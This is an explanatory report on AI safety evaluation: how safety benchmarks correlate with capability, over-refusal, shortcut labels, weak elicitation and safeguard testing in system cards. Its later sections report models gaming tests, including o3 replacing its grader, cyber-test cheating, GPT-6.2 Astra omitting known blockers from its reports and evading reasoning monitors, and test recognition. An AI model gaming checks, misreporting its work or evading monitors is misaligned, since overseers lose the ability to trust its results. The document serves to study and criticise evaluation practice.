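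TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts answers more of the questions correctly, whether or not it is honest. The benchmark's ranking of models matched their ranking by general capability about as closely as SAT mathematics scores match ACT scores. The correlation with capability fell to 0.33 when models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether the answers were true, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment". It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative.

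ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong, which a person with no scruples could do. MACHIAVELLI measures what a model does when it can gain by harming others. This difference may explain why the two benchmarks' correlations with general capability have opposite signs, though the researchers warn against relying on such distinctions without measurement.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the two calibration results show how a formula can let capability in. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. It splits into two parts:

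Brier score = calibration error + average of *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that an answer is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, and the more accurate model gets the better score. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare calibration techniques on a single model. Root-mean-square calibration error uses only the first part of the formula, so it suits comparisons between models better.

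The paper's clearest case of actual misuse involves BBQ. The benchmark includes questions that can be answered from the text, for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on these answerable questions mostly measure reading comprehension, but Google reported them among the safety metrics for its Gemma models.

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of AI safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Ten of their 22 main results for language models show correlations with capability above 0.4. Four of those ten are Chatbot Arena, another test of which answers people prefer, and a science exam and a reading test that researchers have used in experiments on supervising AI. Ren and colleagues had a reason to include them, because other people present work on these tests as alignment research. But few readers of a model card would take any of the four for a safety result, and without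 them the count is six out of 18.

Members of the team helped create WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and ETHICS, so they also had a stake in some of the results. Since ETHICS did badly, the selection doesn't look self-serving.

### Why stronger models can look less safe

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer, and each correct answer lowers a model's safety score. Models that do better on general biology questions usually do better on the dangerous ones too, so the most capable models get the worst safety scores.

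Ren and colleagues say that a test on which more capable models score worse is not prone to safetywashing, which is true in the sense that a company can't improve its score by training a bigger model. But the test's correlation with capability is −0.88, at least as strong as TruthfulQA's 0.81. A dangerous-capability evaluation should correlate strongly with capability, so a good score on one isn't evidence of a model's restraint.

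Jailbreak results are harder to interpret, since a weak model may fail to give harmful help because it can't follow a complicated prompt or doesn't know the answer. Among the base models, which have had no training to refuse, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79, compared with −0.31 among chat models. Safety training probably explains much of this difference, since it teaches capable models to refuse requests they could otherwise answer.

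For sycophancy, the correlation with general capability was almost the same in base models (−0.66) as in chat models (−0.67), so assistant training can't be the whole cause. A model has to work out what the user believes before it can agree, and stronger models are probably better at that.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' online summary of their paper, raised the most serious objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers have probably given newer models more safety training. A correlation between capability and safety scores might therefore result from how companies happened to develop models, and be weak evidence about the benchmark itself. The commenter added that someone could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received a lot of safety training.

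One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't prove causation and depend on which models are in the sample, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The researcher also suggested calculating the correlations within one family of models or among models trained in the same way.

Among base models, which have had no safety training, TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores both correlated with capability at 0.70, so safety training can't explain much of the correlation. Developers may have chosen better training text for newer base models, which could explain part of it, but general knowledge is the simpler explanation for these two tests.

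A second objection is that a quality can improve with capability and still matter for safety. If a new model gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses because it knows more medicine, its users are safer, even if the company's safety work didn't cause the improvement. Ren and colleagues ask developers not to claim improved safety unless they have improved it relative to capability. That goes too far if it rules out reporting a real reduction in harm. A company could truthfully say that the new model gives fewer dangerous answers, as long as it doesn't credit a safety technique that it hasn't tested separately.

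They would reply that capability also brings new dangers. A model that knows more about doses may also know more about poisons, so a better truthfulness score doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. They also have a point that safety research money does more good when it goes to problems that don't shrink as models get bigger.

Another commenter pointed out that correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.9, but the best model is only 0.4 percentage points ahead of the worst. Nobody could advertise a gap that small as a breakthrough, and a safety technique that added five points would stand out. One of the researchers accepted that this is usually true and that the paper should have said so more clearly. However, a narrow spread can also mean that the test is too easy or too noisy to separate the models.

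The commenter who raised the question of history also asked why the researchers hadn't calculated the capability score by simply averaging the 12 tests. The researchers replied that principal component analysis gives more weight to tests that separate models well, but that a plain average would probably have led to similar conclusions.

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by altering a single model and seeing how its scores change. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its capability score doesn't, the safety test is probably measuring something besides competence. This method avoids comparing models of different ages, but it shows only that the safety score can change, and the test could still be measuring something other than safety.

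### Larger and newer comparisons

The strongest models in the 2024 study are far behind current ones, so the pattern may not hold today. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. After dropping eight benchmarks that couldn't rank the models reliably, they grouped the rest by the quality each was supposed to measure. They then tested construct validity by checking whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly.

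The average correlation between tests in the same group was 0.29 lower for safety tests than for capability tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety qualities. This supports the 2024 result only weakly, because the average difference was just 0.04. The researchers add that low agreement needn't mean the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

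The result for BBQ is more worrying, because developers rely on it. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, by 0.15 on average. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, a model might choose the stereotyped answer because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy also includes the questions that can be answered from the passage, which probably strengthens the correlation with reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that either company reported.

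The scoring method also mattered. Tests that use an AI judge to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when the tests were supposed to measure different qualities. In one comparison, whether two tests both used an AI judge predicted their agreement far better than whether they covered the same subject. Three safety results that a developer reports from the same kind of test may therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

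Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. Tests of unsafe behaviour, including WMDP and a sycophancy test, still had strong negative correlations with capability. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the researchers marked each refusal as wrong, so its score may greatly understate its knowledge of weapons. A commenter on the 2024 paper had predicted a similar effect, that new safeguards could eventually make the correlation for hazardous knowledge positive.

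Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. How strongly safety scores correlated with capability depended on the scoring rule, even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions show something unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on the safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while the success rate on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16.

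The researchers also nearly reported a trade-off between two kinds of safety that disappeared when they tested more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 for those seven models but 0.02 for all 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

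AgentHarm can favour weak models because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best score among the 18 models (0.89 out of 1), which may be partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed.

Capability doesn't fully explain safety scores, however. After adjusting for scores on MMLU and a science exam, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they should agree, and general knowledge didn't explain this agreement. Models with similar capability also differed in safety by developer. This accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance, although the sample included only a few models from each developer. Buyers can therefore benefit from comparing the safety scores of models that are about equally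 capable.

Wider reviews have found problems beyond capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommended borrowing methods from engineers, who have long experience estimating how likely a failure is. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and noted that, in several of them, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A test of whether a model can spot danger, which is largely a matter of capability, may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will act.

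### Refusing by keyword and refusing too much

A safety score can also rise because a model refuses more requests, including harmless ones. A crude filter that refuses any request containing a word such as "kill" or "poison" would score 95% on a test where 95 of 100 harmful requests contain one of these words. It would also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program or whether chocolate is poisonous to dogs. If 80 of 100 harmless requests contained one of the words, it would answer only 20. A test made up only of harmful requests can't show that the filter only matches words.

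Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests "over-refusal" and have built separate benchmarks for it, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, scored so that higher was better on both. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. The correlation was −0.51 among older models and −0.30 among newer ones. Developers may be getting better at avoiding the trade-off, but the researchers didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. Over-refusal is one of the few safety qualities that was clearly distinct from capability in the tests, so developers can't count on a bigger model to fix it.

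R-Judge has a similar weakness in its main metric. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, and its F1 score combines two figures for the "unsafe" label: the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches everything, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. If *u* is the share of unsafe records, its score is

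F1 = 2*u* ÷ (1 + *u*) = 1.054 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69.

Wang and colleagues found that a program that labels every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Llama-3.1-8B behaved almost the same way, recognising only 4% of the safe records as safe. Balanced accuracy reveals this behaviour, because always giving the same answer scores exactly 0.5.

Developers can guard against this by publishing both safety and capability results, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.1. But of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues classified, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing might do very well on them.

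### Guessing the label without seeing the danger

Some safety benchmarks show a model a photograph along with a request. For example, asking how to keep a bonfire going is ordinary if the photograph shows the fire in a pit, but alarming if the fire is next to trees. The benchmark labels each case "safe" or "unsafe", and the model is supposed to tell them apart. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) audits six such benchmarks to examine how well the labels can be guessed without looking at the photograph.

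Most answers in the chat portion of a benchmark called MSSBench could be guessed from the image's dimensions. The safe photographs came from a standard collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the web images were usually larger. A rule that called an image unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels got 82.3% of the 1,200 cases right. The auditors then released a corrected set of 88 pairs in which the two images match in size.

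| | All 1,200 cases | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 50.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 66.5% |

On the full set, only Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, which was statistically level with Muse Spark and DeepSeek and ahead of the other four models. The commercial models did about as well or better on the corrected set, apart from a small drop for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the auditors found no sign that the models had relied on image size, so the flaw doesn't show that anyone cheated. But it does let a model score over 80% without understanding danger at all, and a developer that trained on similar images might produce such a model by accident.

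File size was a weak clue on the other five benchmarks, where rules based on it reached at most 58.2%, but some of these benchmarks had different problems. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe versions of a case share one image, so they differ only in the wording of the request. Barrios and Barrios removed the images and asked 14 small open models to rate the risk from the text alone. The best model rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one 91% of the time. HoliSafe may still be a reasonable test of dangerous requests, but it doesn't test whether a model understands the image. In another part of MSSBench, which uses simulated scenes, the models did little better than chance when the two requests in a pair were identical. The auditors found no shortcut in VSCBench, which pairs the same request with different photographs.

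The audit also found that a model can detect a danger without mentioning it. In one pair of prompts, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. Two small models rated the second scene as riskier. When asked the question without any instruction about safety, both gave camera advice and neither mentioned the track.

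Across 150 pairs of scenes, the same two models rated the unsafe scene as riskier at least 92% of the time. But one model warned in 55% of its answers about unsafe scenes and 45% of its answers about safe ones, and the other warned about a quarter of the time in both. A correct risk rating doesn't help the person on the track unless it leads to a warning. Both models are much smaller than the ones most people use, and larger ones may behave better.

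## How system cards turn test results into claims of safety

The two small models that rated the railway track as risky but gave camera advice anyway had an ability that their ordinary answers didn't show. A hidden ability matters more when it is dangerous. Testers who ask in the wrong way or give a model too few tools may conclude that it can't help to build a weapon when it can.

On a mathematics or coding benchmark, a developer has good reason to elicit a model's best performance, because a higher score helps to sell the model. A dangerous-capability evaluation reverses the incentive, since a high score may oblige the company to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the launch. Weak elicitation takes less work and also gives the more convenient result. A team that keeps improving its scaffold after a disappointing coding score, but stops when a model fails a weapons test, will underestimate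 the danger even if it believes it tested fairly.

### From a threat to a release decision

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic, so developers infer the risk from the model's performance on harmless tasks. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is an example.

The threat is that an expert could use the model to create a new pathogen, which OpenAI's framework classes as a "Critical" biological risk. In the stand-in task, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI concedes that the experiment isn't directly relevant to the threat, but thinks that a more advanced version of the same skill could help someone design pathogens. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better, and OpenAI set the danger threshold at 9.40. Astra scored 13.13, and a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous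 requests, scored 12.58.

The score is the only measurement in this argument. OpenAI set the threshold, a task it describes as difficult, using a statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. People also had to judge whether these viruses are a fair substitute for human pathogens, and how much weight to give one result relative to the others. An internal safety group then recommended whether the safeguards were good enough for a launch, and OpenAI's leaders decided. The conclusion may well be right, but comparing 13.13 with 9.40 makes it look more exact than it is.

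Even a very low score can be hard to interpret. In an older test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to a target, and asked which ones bind. It didn't tell them how many do. The danger threshold was 30%. Astra and a helpful-only version of it both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. But picking one protein at random would give the right answer about 20% of the time. Unless OpenAI adjusts the score for guessing, a lack of biology knowledge alone can't explain Astra's zero. Astra may usually have named several proteins, or none.

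OpenAI doesn't explain the zero, but it has retired the test, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had inferred that each question had a single right answer. They did so from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

### What 30 failures can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 30 attempts at a task that stands in for a crucial step in an attack, and it fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

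(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095.

The model could therefore succeed almost one time in ten. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out lower success rates takes many more trials.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
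| 1,000 | 0.3% |

This calculation accounts for bad luck but not for weak elicitation. Suppose a task has five steps and the model, without the right tools, gets each one right half the time. It will complete about 3% of its attempts, and there is a 39% chance that it fails all 30. If better tools raise its success rate on each step to 80%, the same model completes 33% of its attempts. Testers would not discover this higher rate by running more trials without the tools, even a thousand of them.

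The cyber tests of Astra show how much the set-up can matter. Irregular, a security company, tested the model without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If each of the seven hardest challenges were a single independent trial, failing all of them would be compatible with a success rate of 35%.

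OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access, up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work. It broke through the defences of a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap between their results. But anyone who had only Irregular's result could have argued that Astra fell short of the Critical level, which concerns attacks on hardened systems.

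### How three developers explained their results in 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported these tests. The companies published scores and said that their models weren't too dangerous, but mostly didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's biology results for o3 are the clearest case. The company reported four tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability, but didn't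 say how it had reached that view or what score would have changed it.

o3 may have been below the threshold. A model can answer laboratory questions better than an expert and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. But OpenAI needed to make that argument, because the scores alone suggested that o3 was above the threshold.

The other case concerns elicitation. In one test of whether a model could carry out AI research, Google DeepMind at first gave the model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. If these were simple success rates and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough to reach the higher score.

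Anthropic's tests raised a similar doubt. On part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested them. METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why they differed. Stein-Perlman admits to picking such examples by hand, because companies reveal too little about their methods for a systematic comparison. The examples show that elicitation can go badly wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

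A reader objected that tests of this kind require little long-term memory, which most real projects depend on, so a high score may exaggerate how much a model could help a criminal. This is a reasonable argument for requiring a very high score before calling a model dangerous, but a company should still state the threshold it uses.

In the comments under the analysis, Stein-Perlman also wrote, "Maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter." Stein-Perlman thought good tests were better than none, but that the results would probably have little effect on what companies trained, released or protected, and that it wasn't obvious they helped governments either.

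Events in 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments. It then tightened its internal controls and paused work that didn't comply with them. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI also cancelled a launch that September. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that internal tests had found the model acting deceptively, taking actions without permission and misreporting what it had done. OpenAI based that decision on the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence against Stein-Perlman's doubt. The Astra case is more direct evidence, but OpenAI did release the model, with stronger safeguards.

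### When safety began to depend on safeguards

By the time of that analysis, Anthropic had already said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High in biology. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. OpenAI gave the same explanation for GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI soon took similar positions on their strongest models.

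This change reduced the incentive for weak elicitation. Once a company treats a model as High, it must apply the safeguards for that level even if the model scores poorly on the tests. The incentive remains at the next level, Critical, so the tests for Critical biological risk deserve the closest reading.

It also changed what a developer has to prove. A company that says its safeguards make a capable model safe needs evidence that the safeguards withstand repeated attempts by determined attackers and are switched on in every product that offers the model. It must also stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's filters. If the model can act on its own, the company also has to show that the model won't cause harm without being asked to.

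Developers' evidence on these points was uneven in 2025. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had decent evidence that their filters against biological misuse were robust, but not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about how its safeguards worked. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests even under attack, yet the model didn't refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have meant its filters to be narrow, but it hadn't described them well enough to confirm this.

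Claims about preventing model theft were weaker. Anthropic said it could keep out organised criminals, but its claim did not cover theft by many of its own staff. Google claimed only the second of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Stein-Perlman believed this claim but considered that level too low. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but did not specify which attackers this covered.

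OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the fixed jailbreak prompts described in Astra's system card came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, which helps check that the model hadn't just learned to recognise attacks it had seen in training.

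Refusals are only one layer of protection. If 8.5% of attacks get past them and a separate filter misses 5% of attacks (an invented figure), about 0.4% succeed, provided the two layers fail independently. If the filter instead misses half of the attacks that get past the refusals, 4.25% succeed, ten times as many. OpenAI says that it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its filters to make them less likely to fail together. The best evidence that this works would be the success rate of attacks on the complete system, reported alongside the rate for each layer.

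### Scores with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argue that companies should publish both what a model can do without its safeguards and what it does with them. They illustrate the point with four models that were already fairly old. They estimated each model's knowledge with the chemistry questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

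| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge scores and the compliance rates to see that GPT-4o was the model that both knew a lot and often helped. If they saw only the knowledge scores, o1 would look as dangerous as GPT-4o, and if they saw only the compliance rates, they would miss that o1 knows far more than Gemini and would be a bigger problem if its safeguards failed.

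The researchers set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and they admit that both are arbitrary. With a knowledge threshold of 50%, Claude would have counted as highly knowledgeable too. They also lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they relied on WMDP's questions being mild enough for the models to answer. This approach no longer works well, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused two-thirds of the questions when Desai and colleagues ran the test. Outsiders who want to measure a current model's knowledge increasingly need the developer to give them a version without safeguards.

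SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, had that kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the best recent example of what the second set of scores can reveal. In one test, an agent tries to get a dangerous DNA sequence past the screening software that protects commercial DNA suppliers. With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every request, so a card that reported only this result would have shown a perfect refusal rate. But an early version refused only 2.1% of requests when the external filters were off, which showed that one layer of protection was almost completely missing.

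SecureBio received the model on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all the requests even with the filters off, and released the model on November 17. Refusals without the filters matter because a jailbreak may defeat the filters, and some trusted customers use the model without them.

In the same assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts, but SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. It scores 60% by this method, but 36% if refusals count as wrong. The higher figure is the better estimate of what the model knows, if the refused questions aren't much harder than the rest. The lower figure is closer to the help a user would receive.

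OpenAI's scores for Astra differ widely by level of access. Under its ordinary cyber safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack. In Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved security teams more access, it completed 92%. Both results favour OpenAI's plan, since defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent. But a criminal who took over an approved account could gain the same capability, a risk OpenAI includes in its analysis.

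### Reading the cards from the second half of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but how much risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Some of the evidence is hard to interpret. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for jailbreaks, which measures effort rather than success. It also says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but that could mean a rise from 1% to 10% or from 9% to 90%.

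OpenAI is more informative about everyday harms. It replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply, and used the results to forecast how often the model would break the company's rules. The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% of replies for the previous model to 0.07% for the new one, a 40% increase. OpenAI published this increase and judged that the model still met its "safety bar", but gave no numerical threshold for that bar.

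Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does well on some of the same points. It gives the harmless response rate with and without standing instructions, and it includes results from Gray Swan's automated attack on the safeguards. The attack got nothing useful on any of the 100 plainly harmful questions. If those questions were a random sample, the safeguards' true failure rate against this attack could still be as high as 3%, and a skilled person might do better than a program. In the review *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads most of these cards closely, complains that OpenAI's cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain.

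OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published the same month as Anthropic's, is strongest on cybersecurity. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Contamination is less worrying here than on an ordinary benchmark because it makes a model look more dangerous, which leads to more caution.

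OpenAI leaves more to judgement on self-improvement, its term for a model's ability to speed up AI research. Astra solved 78.05% of the problems, or 32 of 41, in a test based on real bugs from the company's own experiments. OpenAI calls this below its threshold for the High level but doesn't give the threshold in the text. With so few problems, a score of 78% is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 88%, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin.

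The summary at the top of the card also leaves out an exception shown in the tables. In it, OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%, alongside a large safety gain. OpenAI acknowledges the drop beside the table but not in the summary.

Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for admitting this rather than avoiding the question. In the highlights that open the new card, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance had got worse in some respects, so the company adjusted what the model would refuse. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors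 that read its reasoning.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section titled "Blocker Deception". The release announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the problem appeared in two tests, where the model might, for example, fail to mention a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduce these omissions.

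This result doesn't help to sell the model, so publishing it is good evidence of candour. OpenAI also reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz doubts that this is reassuring, because a more capable model that recognises tests more often may behave worse outside them.

The biology results depend heavily on expert opinion. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, but the test covers only 21 results, from seven academics. In another, the model runs, without help, weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result on that test, so no score could have counted as a failure.

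OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative threats. Specialists who use a model freely may well learn more than a multiple-choice test would show. But these two used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with little specialised knowledge, so their conclusion is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model. OpenAI published their overall conclusion but not the findings behind it.

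### Why developers leave things out

Developers usually withhold details for security reasons. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that specific findings from the two experts could draw attention to harmful biological ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the company withheld the names of the browser and operating system the model had broken into, because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. It also keeps its detailed attack scenarios private, though it showed some to trusted outsiders. These are good reasons, and showing the material to outsiders is a sensible way to have it checked without publishing it.

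Commercial secrecy probably plays a part too. OpenAI's debugging test uses bugs from its own research, and another test has the model write code for hardware that the company designed. Competitors could learn a good deal about how OpenAI works if it published either test in full. But outsiders can't repeat a test that isn't published in full, so the company has to describe it more completely.

The lack of agreed thresholds is a more basic problem. Nobody knows what score on a virology exam would show that a novice could make a weapon, and a company that picks a number may have to defend it after the evidence changes. STREAM, a reporting standard for these evaluations, is one attempt to settle what developers should disclose. But a company can say what result would change its own conclusion without its rivals' agreement. Stein-Perlman thought this should be easy, and OpenAI did it when it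 published a figure of 9.40 for its virus test, which seems of little use to an attacker.

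## Models that cheat on tests or recognise them

A threshold is only useful if the scores compared with it reflect what the model can or will do, and a model's own behaviour can make its score misleading. In reward hacking, the model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task as intended, which usually makes it look more capable than it is. In evaluation awareness, the model recognises that it is being tested, and if it then behaves better, it will look safer than it is in ordinary use. Either can happen even if the developer ran the test honestly.

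### How often models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the program that graded its work with one that always gave full marks. The model reward-hacked in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, another of METR's sets of tasks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched the records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported in December 2025 that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Some had looked up answers online, and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. The 4.8% came from a test in which some models crashed a server instead of exploiting a particular flaw in it, as the task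 required.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more systematic study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The study defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

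AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the record of each run, including the tested model's actions and any available reasoning, and mark where cheating occurred. Researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

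All five models tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
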